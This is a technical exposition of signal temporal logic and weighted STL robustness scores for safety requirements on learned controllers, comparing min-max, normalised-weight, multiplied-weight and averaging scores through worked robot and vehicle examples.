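# Weighted Signal Temporal Logic as a Specification Language for Safety Constraints on Learned Controllers

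## Signal temporal logic and its robustness score

Signal temporal logic (STL) is a formal language for requirements on quantities that change over time, such as the position of a robot or the speed of a car. Maler and Nickovic (2004) introduced it in *Monitoring Temporal Properties of Continuous Signals* to check the recorded behaviour of continuous systems. An STL formula joins inequalities on the measured quantities with logical operators (and, or, not) and temporal operators (always, eventually, until). The temporal operators carry time bounds, so a formula can require a robot to stay at least 2 metres from a pedestrian for the next 10 seconds. The older linear temporal logic works on discrete sequences of true-or-false statements. STL adds continuous signals and explicit time limits, as Tumova, Verhagen and Vahs (2026) explain in *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning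 and control*.

The robustness score of an STL formula measures how well or how badly a signal satisfies the formula. The usual version comes from *Robust Satisfaction of Temporal Logic over Real-Valued Signals* (Donzé and Maler, 2010). *Specifying User Preferences using Weighted Signal Temporal Logic* (Mehdipour, Vasile and Belta, 2020) proposes weighted STL (wSTL), which changes this score by attaching positive weights to the operators.

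Such formulas can be applied to a learned controller, which is a rule that chooses actions and gets its parameters from data or from trial and error. An example is a neural network that turns camera images into steering angles. Nobody can tell from the network's parameters whether the car will keep its distance, but anyone with a specification (a formula built from the pieces below) can check the car's behaviour against it. A planner can search for a trajectory that satisfies the specification, and a training procedure can adjust the controller's parameters to raise the robustness score. A tester can search for situations that make the score negative, and a monitor can compute the score while the system runs.

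### Signals, predicates and operators

A signal is a function from time to one or more real numbers. A predicate is an inequality on the signal at one instant, written f(x) ≥ 0, where f is a function of the signal's values and need not be linear. If d is the distance to the pedestrian in metres, the requirement of at least 2 metres becomes d − 2 ≥ 0. Predicates are written this way because the value of f will later serve as the margin.

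Signal temporal logic builds formulas from predicates using six operators. Below, φ and ψ are any formulas, t is the current time, and the bounds a and b are measured from t.

- *φ and ψ* holds when both parts hold at t. The car drives below 50 km/h and stays in its lane.
- *φ or ψ* holds when at least one part holds at t. The robot stands at its charger or has more than 30 percent of its charge left.
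- *not φ* holds when φ fails at t. The robot is not on the epoxy floor.
- *always[a,b] φ* holds when φ holds at every moment from t + a to t + b. For the next 10 seconds the car keeps 2 metres from the cyclist.
- *eventually[a,b] φ* holds when φ holds at one moment or more from t + a to t + b. The robot reaches its dock within the next 5 steps.
- *φ until[a,b] ψ* holds when ψ holds at some moment t′ from t + a to t + b and φ holds from t up to t′. The car stands still at the crossing until, within 20 seconds, the last pedestrian has left it.

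"Not", "and" and "until" are enough to define the other operators. "Eventually φ" is the same as "true until φ", "always φ" is "not eventually not φ", and "or" follows from "and" with "not". Definitions of "until" differ on whether φ must also hold at the instant t′. *Robust Control for Signal Temporal Logic Specifications using Discrete Average Space Robustness* (Lindemann and Dimarogonas, 2016) requires this, whereas the satisfaction rule of Tumova and colleagues does not. Either convention is fine as long as the score follows it too. A tool that mixed them could give a negative score to a signal that satisfies the formula.

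Temporal operators can be nested. For example, "always[0,7] eventually[0,3] (x > 0)" requires that from every moment between 0 and 7, the signal is positive at some point within the next 3 time units. Some methods support only part of the language. The learning method in *Feasibility-aware Learning of Robust Temporal Logic Controllers using BarrierNet* (2025) works on a fragment that excludes "or", "until" and nested temporal operators.

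### The min-max score

A yes-or-no verdict does not show how close a behaviour came to satisfying or violating a requirement. A car that passes the pedestrian at 1.99 metres and a car that hits him both violate the requirement, and sensor noise could reverse the first verdict. Donzé and Maler therefore kept the structure of the logic but replaced true and false with real numbers, reworking an earlier measure by Fainekos and Pappas. Here, ρ(φ, t) denotes the score of φ at time t.

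| Formula | Score at time t |
|---|---|
| f(x) ≥ 0 | f(x(t)) |
| not φ | −ρ(φ, t) |
| φ and ψ | min( ρ(φ, t), ρ(ψ, t) ) |
| φ or ψ | max( ρ(φ, t), ρ(ψ, t) ) |
| always[a,b] φ | smallest ρ(φ, t′) for t′ from t + a to t + b |
| eventually[a,b] φ | largest ρ(φ, t′) for t′ from t + a to t + b |
| φ until[a,b] ψ | largest value, over t′ from t + a to t + b, of min( ρ(ψ, t′), smallest ρ(φ, t″) for t″ from t to t′ ) |

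"Always" is a long "and" over moments and "eventually" a long "or", hence the same minimum and maximum.

Suppose a robot must always stay at least 2 metres from a person and reach a dock within 5 steps. Let d be its distance to the person and e its distance to the dock, both in metres. The robot has reached the dock when e is at most 0.5. The formula is always[0,5] (d − 2 ≥ 0) and eventually[0,5] (0.5 − e ≥ 0).

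| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| d | 5.0 | 3.8 | 2.9 | 2.4 | 3.1 | 4.0 |
| d − 2 | 3.0 | 1.8 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 1.1 | 2.0 |
| e | 6.0 | 4.6 | 3.3 | 2.0 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| 0.5 − e | −5.5 | −4.1 | −2.8 | −1.5 | −0.4 | 0.3 |

The "always" part takes the smallest entry in its row, 0.4, from step 3. The "eventually" part takes the largest entry in its row, 0.3, from step 5. The "and" takes the smaller of the two, so the score is 0.3 and the robot has done its task. If the robot had passed the person at 1.9 metres at step 3, the "always" part would have scored −0.1, and the whole formula would also have scored −0.1.

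"Until" takes more work. Koll, Rosulek and Abbas (2026), in *Privacy-Preserving Robust Monitoring of Dense-Time Temporal Logic*, go through the formula "x ≥ 0 until[4,9] not (x ≥ 10)" for a signal with the values 3, 11, −2 and −3 at times 0, 5, 7 and 10. From time 0 the window contains the samples at 5 and 7. If the switch happens at 5, the second condition has the margin 10 − 11 = −1. If it happens at 7, the second condition has the margin 12, and the smallest value of x before that was 3, so this option is worth 3. The larger option wins and the score is 3. (In this example x need not stay above 0 at the moment of the switch.)

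The algorithm they describe fills a table with one row per timestamp and one column per sub-formula, working backwards from the last timestamp. Its running time grows with the product of the number of samples, the number of sub-formulas, and the largest number of samples in any one window. For piecewise-continuous signals, Donzé, Ferrère and Maler, in *Efficient Robust Monitoring for STL*, gave an algorithm whose running time is linear in the size of the signal.

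### Soundness, and the trouble with zero

The score is sound, meaning that a signal with a positive score satisfies the formula and one with a negative score violates it. The proof is by induction on the structure of the formula. For a predicate, the sign of f directly determines whether the signal satisfies it. A minimum is positive only if every part is positive, which is what "and" and "always" require. A maximum is positive if any part is positive, which matches "or" and "eventually". For "not", changing the sign of the score swaps satisfaction and violation.

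A robustness score of exactly zero does not determine whether a formula holds. At a distance of exactly 2 metres, the predicate d − 2 ≥ 0 holds and its negation fails, but both score 0 because negation only flips the sign of the score. Donzé and Maler treat the sign of 0 as positive, which gives the right verdict for the predicate and the wrong one for its negation. Koll and colleagues treat 0 as inconclusive. Where a paper describes the score as sound and complete, as *Feasibility Restoration under Conflicting STL Specifications with Pareto-Optimal Refinement* (2026) does, the equivalence between the score's sign and satisfaction needs an exception at zero.

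Donzé and Maler state that if a signal's score has size r, the verdict is the same for every signal whose predicate functions differ from the original's by less than r at each moment. The robot above therefore still completes its task if each distance is off by less than 0.3 metres at each of the six steps. The true tolerance can be larger because, as Lindemann and Dimarogonas point out, the score is only a lower bound on the distance to the nearest signal with the opposite verdict. For example, no signal can violate "x ≥ 0 or not (x ≥ 0)", but the formula's score is only the absolute value of x.

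Because the robustness score ρ is sound, an engineer can put a formula into an optimisation problem as an ordinary inequality. Every accepted trajectory must satisfy a hard constraint, but a trajectory may violate a soft constraint and incur a penalty. In a common form of the control problem, which Mehdipour and colleagues set out, the solver looks for inputs that maximise ρ − λJ subject to ρ > 0, where J is a quantity to keep small, such as control effort, and λ sets its weight relative to ρ. The condition ρ > 0 is a hard constraint, with the minor drawback that it also excludes trajectories that satisfy the formula with zero margin. If the condition is removed and the objective kept, the requirement becomes soft, because a large enough reduction in J can outweigh a negative score.

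### Time horizon and sampling

The time horizon of a formula is how far into the future one must know the signal to compute the verdict. Under Lindemann and Dimarogonas's rule, a predicate has horizon 0, "not" leaves the horizon unchanged, "and" and "or" take the longer horizon of their parts, and a temporal operator with upper bound b adds b to the horizon of the formula inside it. The robot's task has horizon 5, so six samples suffice. The nested formula with bounds 7 and 3 has horizon 10. In a later article, Maler and Ničković use a stabilisation requirement that, after a trigger, a signal must fall below 1 in absolute value within 600 time units and stay there for at least 300, so a monitor may have to wait 900 units after the trigger for a verdict.

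Short recordings can give misleading scores. In Koll and colleagues' table, an "until" whose window contains no samples scores minus infinity. By the same rules, an "always" with an empty window scores plus infinity, because the window contains no sample that could violate the requirement. A log that ends before the window opens therefore gets the best possible score on an "always" requirement, so a tester should compare the log's length with the horizon before interpreting the score. If "always" has no upper time bound, the horizon is infinite, and a finite log can refute the requirement but never confirm it.

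In continuous time the operators range over every instant in the interval, and the minimum and maximum become an infimum and a supremum (greatest lower bound and least upper bound). In discrete time they range over the samples only. A controller that measures its distance five times a second may record 2.1 metres twice in a row even though the distance fell to 1.9 metres in between. Discrete scores carry over to continuous time only under conditions on the signal and the sampling, and *Robust Sampling for MITL Specifications* sets out a framework for this in a close relative of STL. For example, if the distance cannot change faster than 3 metres per second and samples come every 0.2 seconds, every instant is within 0.1 seconds of a sample, so the distance is always within 0.3 metres of the nearest sampled value. An "always" requirement on that distance with a sampled score above 0.3 therefore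 holds between the samples as well.

### Locality and masking

The robot's score equals just one of the twelve margins in its table, the dock distance at step 5. Mehdipour and colleagues distinguish two effects here. Locality means that the signal's value at a single instant sets the score. Masking means that only the most extreme part of the formula contributes to the score. Even if the robot had stayed 20 metres from the person throughout, the score would still be 0.3.

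Donzé and Maler had already noticed locality in their own score. For the formula "eventually x > 0", they drew three signals with the same score: one that is positive for much of the window, one with a short spike, and one that almost misses the deadline. They also added a separate measure of how far events may shift in time before the verdict changes. *Arithmetic-Geometric Mean Robustness for Control from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (Mehdipour, Vasile and Belta, 2019) compares two signals under "eventually[1,4] (x > 0.9)". One stays at 1.0 for the whole window, and the other reaches 1.0 only at time 1. Both score 0.1, but if a disturbance lowers the signals by more than 0.1 at time 1, the second violates the formula while the first still satisfies it.

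An optimiser improves a trajectory only in ways that raise the score. In the same paper, a robot had to visit one region between steps 6 and 10, visit another between steps 11 and 15, and avoid an obstacle. The solver found two different trajectories with the same maximum score of 1. It reached that maximum by visiting each region at full margin for a single step, the last one permitted.

Two parts joined by "and" get a combined score of 0.2 whether they score 0.2 and 0.2 or 0.2 and 1, so the lower score masks the higher one. Masking is worse when the parts have different units. If a robot's position must exceed 5 and its battery level must exceed 30, then at position 6 the score is 1 for every battery level from 31 to 100, so the battery can drain almost to its limit without changing the score. Mehdipour and colleagues recommend scaling all quantities to a common range before computing the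 score.

The minimum still has an advantage for safety requirements, because arriving at the dock on time cannot make up for passing close to the person. Scores that average over parts and moments remove locality and masking. Whether they also keep this advantage depends on how they treat a part with a negative score.

### No place for importance

Plain STL cannot rank requirements. Mehdipour and colleagues give the example of a car on a two-lane road that must reach a green area within 7 steps, stay in its lane and avoid a blocked stretch. No trajectory does all three. The car can drive through the blocked stretch or leave its lane, but either choice violates the formula. Reordering the requirements does not change the score, because the score is the minimum over them. The two trajectories therefore differ in score only by the depth of the violation in metres. Suppose the car would enter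 the blocked area by 0.5 metres or cross the lane marking by 1.5 metres. The scores are −0.5 and −1.5, so an optimiser sends the car into the blocked area, regardless of what is blocking it.

The robustness score also treats every time step in an interval as equally important. Under "eventually[0,5] (x > 0)", the signals 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 and 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 both score 1, although most people who set a deadline would prefer the earlier result.

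Plain STL has workarounds for expressing such preferences, but none is good. Multiplying a predicate's function by 10 leaves the verdict unchanged and makes its violations count ten times as much in the score. But it also makes its satisfaction margins ten times as large, so the requirement meant to be more important becomes less likely to set the score when all requirements are met. Another option is to tighten the formula, for example by requiring the robot to reach the dock within 3 steps instead of 5, but then a robot that arrives at step 4 fails even though its arrival time is acceptable. The weights in wSTL affect only the score, so arrival at step 4 still counts as success and arrival at step 2 can score higher.

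## How weights enter the formula and its score

In a wSTL formula, "and" and "or" have one positive weight for each part they join. "Always" and "eventually" have one weight for each time step in their interval, or a weight function over the interval when time is continuous. Predicates and "not" have no weights.

The meaning of a weight depends on the operator. Every part of an "and" and every moment of an "always" must hold, so Mehdipour and colleagues call these weights importance. An "or" needs only one part and an "eventually" only one moment, so their weights express priority among acceptable options. For the robot that must stay 2 metres from a person and reach its dock within 5 steps, the designer could give the distance requirement weight 4 and the docking requirement weight 2. The six steps of the docking deadline could have weights 6, 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1, so that early arrival counts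 for more.

Time weights can follow any positive function. Mehdipour and colleagues draw one weight function with peaks at four chosen times and another that is high at both ends of the interval and highest at the start. For an "eventually" operator, the four peaks mean that the task should preferably be done at one of those times. For an "always" operator, the requirement must hold throughout the interval but matters most at the peaks.

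A time weight applies to a delay, not to a clock time. In "always[0,7] eventually[0,3] φ", the same inner weights apply to each of the eight windows, so they can favour an early φ in every window but cannot favour φ at time 5 in particular.

The verdict on a signal is that of the STL formula without the weights.

### The sign condition and the soundness proof

Mehdipour and colleagues do not tie wSTL to one score. Each operator has an aggregation function, which takes the weights and the scores of the parts and returns a single number. In plain STL these functions are the minimum and the maximum. A weighted version may be any function that keeps the right sign. For "and" and "always", the result must have the same sign as the smallest part score, and for "or" and "eventually", the same sign as the largest. If A is the function for "and", w the weights and r the part scores, the condition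 is

A(w, r) · min(r) > 0 whenever min(r) ≠ 0.

The preprint by Mehdipour and colleagues required the product of the minimum part score and the weighted score to be positive unless every part score is zero. No function can satisfy this, because part scores of 0 and 1 have a minimum of 0, which makes the product 0. The published version therefore exempts cases where the minimum is zero.

That exemption is slightly too broad. A function that returned 1 for the part scores 0 and 1 would pass the published test. But the formula "not (x ≥ 0) and y ≥ 0" has those part scores at x = 0 and y = 1, so the function would return 1 even though the formula is false. Requiring the function to also return zero whenever the smallest part score is zero (the largest, for "or") would fix this. *A Safe Preference Learning Approach for Personalization with Applications to Autonomous Vehicles* (Karagulle, Aréchiga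 and colleagues, 2023) uses this stronger form, requiring the weighted and plain scores to have the same sign in every case.

Mehdipour and colleagues only sketch the soundness proof, which is short. Soundness here means that a formula's weighted score always has the same sign (positive, negative or zero) as the STL score of the same formula without weights. The proof starts with the predicates and works outwards through the formula.

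- For a predicate, both scores equal f(x).
- For "not", both scores change sign, so they still agree.
- For "and", assume that the signs agree for each part. The smallest weighted score is then positive exactly when all the plain scores are positive, and negative exactly when at least one of them is negative. It therefore has the sign of the smallest plain score, which is the STL score of the whole "and". The aggregation function returns a number with that sign.
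- For "or", the same argument works with the largest score. The steps for "always" and "eventually" copy those for "and" and "or".

Since the sign of the STL score gives the right verdict away from zero, so does the sign of the weighted score.

One function can define all four operators. By De Morgan's law, "φ or ψ" means "not (not φ and not ψ)", so the function for "or" can flip the signs of the part scores, apply A, the function for "and", and flip the sign of the result. "Always" can use the function for "and", and "eventually" the function for "or". Anyone who proposes a new weighted score in this form therefore has to check the sign condition only once. Later logics also rely on preserving signs. *Sound Compilation of Weighted Event Signal Temporal Logic to Timeless Geometric Control* (2026) multiplies the scores of local requirements by positive weights, and its soundness theorem relies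 on the fact that these weights don't change the signs.

### The normalised-weight score

The min-max score in the 2020 paper first divides each weight by the sum of the weights on the same operator, which gives each part a normalised weight w̄. It then multiplies each part's score by a factor that depends on w̄, the operator, and the sign of that score.

| Operator | Factor for a positive part | Factor for a negative part |
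|---|---|---|
| and, always | 1 − w̄ | w̄ |
| or, eventually | w̄ | 1 − w̄ |

The operators "and" and "always" then take the minimum of the products, and "or" and "eventually" take the maximum. In the paper, the factor for "and" is a single expression, (½ − w̄) · sign(r) + ½, which gives the two entries in the first row.

The score of an "and" is the smallest product of factor and margin among its parts. A more important part therefore gets a smaller factor when it is satisfied, which shrinks its product and makes it more likely to set the score. An optimiser then has to widen that part's margin to raise the score. A violated part has a negative margin, so a more important one gets a larger factor, which pushes the product further down and makes it set the minimum.

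Mehdipour and colleagues illustrate this with the formula "always[1,6] (S ≥ 1) and always[2,5] (S ≤ 3)", where the parts have the weights 4 and 2. The normalised weights are 2/3 and 1/3. One signal satisfies both parts with a margin of 0.25, and its score is

min( 1/3 × 0.25, 2/3 × 0.25 ) = 0.083.

Another signal violates both parts by 0.25 and scores

min( 2/3 × −0.25, 1/3 × −0.25 ) = −0.167,

which the preprint prints as −0.166. In both cases the heavier part sets the score. The paper goes on to compare a signal that violates only the heavier part, by 0.5, with one that violates only the lighter part, by 0.75. Their weighted scores are −0.33 and −0.25. Plain STL would rank them the other way round.

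Their example for "or" is "eventually[4,6] (S ≤ 1) or eventually[3,6] (S ≥ 2)" with the weights 10 and 1. One signal reaches the preferred region with a margin of 0.5 and misses the other by 0.8. A second signal misses the preferred region by 1.3 and reaches the other with a margin of 0.5. STL gives both signals 0.5. The weighted scores are

max( 10/11 × 0.5, 10/11 × −0.8 ) = 0.45 and max( 1/11 × −1.3, 1/11 × 0.5 ) = 0.045.

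Both signals still satisfy the formula, but the one that reaches the preferred region scores ten times as high.

### The multiplied-weight score

Karagulle and colleagues use a simpler rule in their work on learning drivers' preferences. They multiply each part by its weight, without normalising and without looking at the sign:

- "and" scores min(w₁r₁, w₂r₂);
- "or" scores max(w₁r₁, w₂r₂);
- "always" takes the smallest, and "eventually" the largest, of the weighted scores over the interval.

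Multiplying by a positive weight doesn't change a value's sign, so the score is sound. If all weights equal 1, the score equals the STL score, as *Expressive Power of WSTL Formulas for Learning to Rank* (2026) points out for the same family of definitions.

The worked example has two signals, s₁ and s₂, and the formula "eventually (−s₁ ≥ 0 and s₂ ≥ 0)". The "and" has weights of 1 and 2, and the "eventually" has one weight for each of the four steps.

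| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −s₁ | −1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| s₂ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| STL score of the "and" | −1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Weighted score of the "and" | −1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Weight of the step | 1.5 | 0.3 | 3 | 1.2 |
| Product | −1.5 | 0.3 | 6 | 2.4 |

The STL score is 2, from step 3. The weighted score is 6, from step 2, because that step has the largest weight.

The number 6 means little by itself. Karagulle and colleagues prove that multiplying all weights on the outermost weighted operator by the same positive number does not change how signals rank, because every score is multiplied by the same factor. Weights further in can also be rescaled if the weights on another operator compensate. In the example, halving the weights on the "and" and doubling those on the "eventually" leaves every score unchanged. A weight therefore has meaning only relative to the other weights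 on the same operator. The overall scale still matters when the score is combined with another term. In the objective ρ − λJ, with the weighted score in place of ρ, doubling the outermost weights has the same effect on the choice of trajectory as halving λ.

Weights cannot separate signals whose STL score is zero, and equality constraints produce such scores. For example, a stop-sign rule that requires a speed v of exactly zero becomes "v ≥ 0 and −v ≥ 0". The smaller of the two margins is never above zero, so every car that stops correctly scores zero on this part. Karagulle and colleagues therefore replace the equality with an indicator signal that is plus infinity while the car stands still and minus infinity otherwise. A car that breaks the rule then scores minus infinity, and the rest of the formula determines the score of a car that obeys it.

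### Weighted until and release

The 2020 paper has no weighted "until". Cardona, Kamale and Vasile added it in 2023, together with "release". In the definition of Karagulle and colleagues, "φ until[a,b] ψ" has two weights, u and v, for each possible switching time t′. The score is the largest value, over t′ from t + a to t + b, of

min( u(t′) · ρ(ψ, t′), v(t′) · smallest ρ(φ, t″) for t″ from t to t′ ),

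where the weighted scores of φ and ψ take the place of ρ if these formulas have weights of their own. The whole waiting period before a switch has a single weight. A designer can thus make a particular switching time more attractive, but cannot say that φ matters more at one moment of the wait than at another.

Suppose the switch at some t′ has a margin of 12 for ψ and the smallest margin of φ during the wait is 3. Without weights, this option has the value min(12, 3) = 3. With v(t′) = 2, its value is min(12, 6) = 6. With v(t′) = 5, its value is min(12, 15) = 12, which is the margin of ψ.

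"φ release[a,b] ψ" requires ψ to hold at each time in the window unless φ has already held. For example, a gripper must stay closed unless the robot has first reached the tray. The formula equals "not (not φ until[a,b] not ψ)", so its score follows from the score for "until" by swapping minimum and maximum. At each t′, the score takes the larger of the weighted margin of ψ and the weighted best margin of φ so far, then the smallest of these values over the window.

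Two details of "until" can cause errors when someone copies the definition into code. *Safe and Optimal Learning from Preferences via Weighted Temporal Logic* (Karagulle, Vasile and Ozay, 2025) attaches the first set of weights to φ and the second to ψ, whereas the 2023 paper does the reverse. The 2023 paper also treats the switching time t′ inconsistently, since its satisfaction rule requires φ only before t′ but its score includes φ at t′. Take "(x ≥ 1) until[0,1] (x ≤ 0)" and the signal 2, −1. The signal satisfies the formula under the paper's rule, since x is 2 before the switch and −1 at the switch, but its unweighted score is −2, and positive weights keep the score negative. The main definition in the 2025 paper scores φ only before t′, which gives this signal an unweighted score of 1.

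### Where the two scores disagree

Both min-max scores are sound, but the same weights can steer a controller in opposite directions depending on which score is used. Suppose a delivery robot drives between a pedestrian and a kerb, with 1 metre of spare room to divide between the two clearances. Let a be the margin towards the pedestrian, with weight 4, and b the margin towards the kerb, with weight 2, so that a + b = 1. The best division makes the two weighted margins equal.

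| Score | Quantity to maximise | Margin to pedestrian | Margin to kerb |
|---|---|---|---|
| STL | min(a, b) | 1/2 m | 1/2 m |
| Normalised weights | min(a/3, 2b/3) | 2/3 m | 1/3 m |
| Multiplied weights | min(4a, 2b) | 1/3 m | 2/3 m |

A designer who gives the pedestrian the larger weight probably wants the robot to keep further away from the pedestrian. The normalised-weight score has this effect, but the multiplied-weight score brings the robot closer than plain STL would.

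If the passage is 1 metre too narrow, so that a + b = −1, the two scores no longer disagree. Maximising the normalised-weight score then means maximising min(2a/3, b/3), and maximising the multiplied-weight score means maximising min(4a, 2b). Both are highest at a = −1/3 and b = −2/3, so the pedestrian requirement has the smaller violation.

Swapping the two weights does not fix the multiplied-weight score. That score always multiplies the pedestrian's margin by c and the kerb's margin by d. When there is spare room, the robot gives the pedestrian the fraction d/(c + d) of it. When room is short, the pedestrian requirement takes the same fraction of the violation. A wider margin in good conditions therefore comes with a deeper violation in bad ones. To get both a wider margin and a shallower violation, the factor has to depend on the margin's sign, as it does in the normalised-weight score.

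For "or" the pattern is reversed. The two scores select the same alternative when several hold, because both then multiply by the weight or something proportional to it, but they can differ when every alternative fails. Mehdipour and colleagues include a signal that is equally far from a region with weight 10 and a region with weight 1. If that distance is, say, 0.4, normalised weights give −0.036 for the preferred region and −0.36 for the other. The maximum is −0.036, so an optimiser moves the signal towards the preferred region. Multiplied weights give −4 and −0.4, so the maximum comes from the less preferred region and the optimiser moves the signal there.

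The normalised-weight score has its own weakness in a long "and", where weights affect margins much less than they affect violations. Suppose one of ten requirements has weight 4 and the other nine have weight 1. When all of them hold, the factors are 9/13 for the heavy requirement and 12/13 for the rest. If the requirements trade off against each other, maximising the score gives the heavy one only a third more margin than each of the others. When all of them fail, the factors are 4/13 and 1/13, so a violation of the heavy requirement counts four times as much as an equal violation of any other.

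These differences affect how to interpret weights learned from data. *Neural Network for Weighted Signal Temporal Logic* (2021) introduces weights on the idea that a part with a larger weight has more influence on the overall score. Karagulle and colleagues, in the 2025 paper, likewise take a learned weight to measure the relative importance of a requirement or a moment. With multiplied weights, this interpretation works for violations of an "and". If all the requirements hold, a large weight makes each metre of a requirement's margin count for more, but it also makes that requirement's weighted margin less likely to be the smallest, and only the smallest affects the score. A large learned weight can then mean that people hardly cared about extra margin on that requirement.

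### Unit weights, single steps and short intervals

Mehdipour and colleagues note that the normalised-weight score is not idempotent, so combining parts with equal scores does not always give that score. This matters more in practice than they suggest. The figures below are calculated from their definition.

When all weights are 1, the normalised-weight score can differ from the STL score, although one would expect them to match. Take an "eventually" over 10 steps that succeeds at one step with a margin of 1. Each step has a normalised weight of 0.1, so the score is 0.1. Now take an "always" over 20 steps with a smallest margin of 0.2. Each step has a normalised weight of 0.05, so the factor is 0.95 and the score is 0.19. If an "and" with equal weights joins the two, the "always" is the tighter requirement under STL, at 0.2 against 1. Under the normalised-weight score, the "eventually" is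 tighter, so an optimiser works on it first, although nobody has expressed a preference.

The score now also depends on the number of steps in the interval. Extending the deadline of that "eventually" from 10 steps to 20 makes the requirement easier to meet, but its score falls from 0.1 to 0.05 if the signal still succeeds at only one step. Sampling at a higher rate can also lower the score, because it adds steps to the interval.

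When a requirement is violated, the score for an "always" shrinks more than the score for an "eventually". An "always" over 20 steps that fails by 1 metre scores −0.05, while an "eventually" over 10 steps that misses its target by 0.1 metres scores −0.09. The 0.1-metre miss therefore counts as worse than the 1-metre failure.

The paper's examples seem to avoid this by using the plain minimum for operators without written weights. In the example with weights 4 and 2, the "always" parts cover 6 and 4 steps. If 0.25 is their ordinary STL margin and the normalisation applies to them too, the two scores become 0.069 and −0.028 instead of 0.083 and −0.167. Skipping the normalisation for unweighted operators is sensible, but it makes the score jump when weights are added. The 10-step "eventually" scores 1 without weights and about 0.1 once a designer changes one weight from 1 to 1.001.

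For an operator with N parts, multiplying the factor w̄ by N and the factor 1 − w̄ by N/(N − 1) removes the jump. With equal weights, both factors are then 1, so the score equals the STL score. The corridor example keeps its solution because the ratio between the two factors does not change.

The correction does not help an operator with a single part. That part's normalised weight w̄ is 1, so if it is satisfied, "and" and "always" multiply its score by 0. The soundness proof in the published paper excludes this case by assuming that every normalised weight lies strictly between 0 and 1. But the case occurs in practice, for example in "always[3,3] φ", which requires φ at step 3 only. If φ holds there with a margin of 5, the "always" scores 0, and a solver that requires a positive score rejects the signal. "Eventually[3,3] φ" means the same thing but scores 5. If φ fails by 5, the "always"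 scores −5 and the "eventually" scores 0. A program should therefore pass the score of a single part through unchanged.

In continuous time, the score's soundness depends on the unit of time, because normalising the weights can flip the sign. The preprint divides the weight function by its integral over the interval, so a constant weight on an interval of length L becomes 1/L at each instant. For a satisfied "always", the margin is multiplied by 1 − 1/L. If L is half a second, this factor is 1 − 2 = −1, and a margin of 0.2 scores −0.2, which falsely indicates a violation. With time in milliseconds, L is 500, the factor is 0.998, and the sign is correct.

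Even on a 10-second interval, a weight function with a sharp peak can still exceed 1 after normalisation. The published version defines the score for discrete time, and a remark extends it to continuous time by replacing sums with integrals, which brings the problem back. Multiplied weights avoid this problem as long as the weight function stays above some fixed positive number. If it fell towards zero, the infimum of the products could be zero even though every margin was at least 1.

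### Weights and units

A weight on an "and" or an "or" also converts between units. Suppose a car has a distance margin of 0.5 metres and a speed margin of 5 km/h, with weights 4 and 1. The multiplied-weight score is min(4 × 0.5, 1 × 5) = 2, set by the distance. If an engineer switches the distance to centimetres but doesn't change the weights, the score becomes min(4 × 50, 1 × 5) = 5, set by the speed, even though the car behaves the same. To keep the old meaning, the engineer would have to divide the distance weight by 100. With distance in metres, the weights 4 and 1 mean that 1 metre of distance margin counts as much as 4 km/h of speed margin, not that one requirement matters more in general.

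Normalising the weights does not solve this, because it only divides them by their sum and leaves the margins in their original units. In the same example, the normalised weights are 0.8 for distance and 0.2 for speed. Changing the unit of distance from metres to centimetres raises the distance product from 0.1 to 10 while the speed product stays at 4, so the smaller product again changes from distance to speed.

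To put all quantities on a common scale, Karagulle, Vasile and Ozay rescale every signal and threshold in their Formula 1 race data to the range from 0 to 1. This rescaling also affects how much a unit of each signal counts in the score. They rescale each year's race separately, so if lap times span 10 seconds in one year and 20 in another, a margin of 1 second becomes 0.1 in the first race and 0.05 in the second. A second then counts less in the second race, even with the same weight. One extreme recording can have a similar effect, because it widens the range and so shrinks every other margin on that signal.

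A designer who sets weights by hand can avoid the dependence on recorded data by dividing each margin by an amount that practitioners would consider comfortable, such as 1 metre of clearance or 10 percent of battery charge. The weights then apply to margins on a common scale, which a change of units does not affect because the margin and the reference amount change together. Weights on the time steps of a single "always" or "eventually" do not need this scaling, since the margins at all steps come from the same formula.

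## Weighted scores that average or smooth

Many planners and training procedures improve a trajectory by following the gradient of its score, which is the rate at which the score changes with each margin. Because of locality and masking, the gradient of a min-max score, weighted or not, is zero for every margin but one. If a robot comes too close to a person at step 3 and stops too far from its dock at step 5, following the gradient corrects only one of these faults. The gradient also jumps whenever a different margin becomes the smallest. For these reasons, *RRTη* (Ahmad, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses an averaging score to plan robot motion.

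Uzun, Elango and colleagues (2024), in *Optimization with Temporal and Logical Specifications via Generalized Mean-based Smooth Robustness Measures*, show the effect of closely approximating the minimum and maximum in an example with five requirements. When the requirements were joined by "and", only the lowest value rose noticeably at each iteration, so making all five positive took many iterations. When they were joined by "or", only the highest value rose, and the optimiser never switched to another alternative. This is a problem if the robot cannot reach the alternative that starts out closest.

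Masking also makes it harder for a learning algorithm to find improvements by trial and error, as Varnai and Dimarogonas (2020) point out in *On Robustness Metrics for Learning STL Tasks*, where they call it shadowing.

### The weighted average score

Mehdipour and colleagues' second score in the 2020 paper, weighted AGM robustness, replaces the minimum and maximum with weighted arithmetic and geometric means. Let r₁, …, r_N be the scores of the parts and w̄₁, …, w̄_N their normalised weights. The score for "and" and "always" has two cases:

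- If every part is positive, it is the weighted geometric mean r₁^w̄₁ × … × r_N^w̄_N.
- Otherwise, it is the weighted sum of the negative parts, w̄₁ · min(r₁, 0) + … + w̄_N · min(r_N, 0).

The positive parts add nothing in the second case, so a wide margin on one requirement cannot make up for the violation of another. If the smallest part is exactly zero, the score is zero. The score therefore always has the same sign as the smallest part and is sound.

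The rules for "or" and "eventually" follow from De Morgan's law. If all parts are negative, the score is minus the weighted geometric mean of their absolute values. Otherwise, it is the weighted sum of the positive parts.

The robot must stay at least 2 metres from a person for steps 0 to 5 and reach its dock by step 5. Its distance margins were 3.0, 1.8, 0.9, 0.4, 1.1 and 2.0, and its only positive docking margin was 0.3, at step 5. The distance requirement has weight 4, the docking requirement has weight 2, and all time steps have equal weights.

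- The "always" part scores (3.0 × 1.8 × 0.9 × 0.4 × 1.1 × 2.0)^(1/6) = 1.27.
- The "eventually" part scores 0.3/6 = 0.05.
- The whole formula scores 1.27^(2/3) × 0.05^(1/3) = 0.43.

If the robot is 1.9 metres from the person at step 3, the margin there is −0.1. The "always" part then scores −0.1/6 = −0.017, and the whole formula scores 2/3 × −0.017 = −0.011. The successful docking does not change this score.

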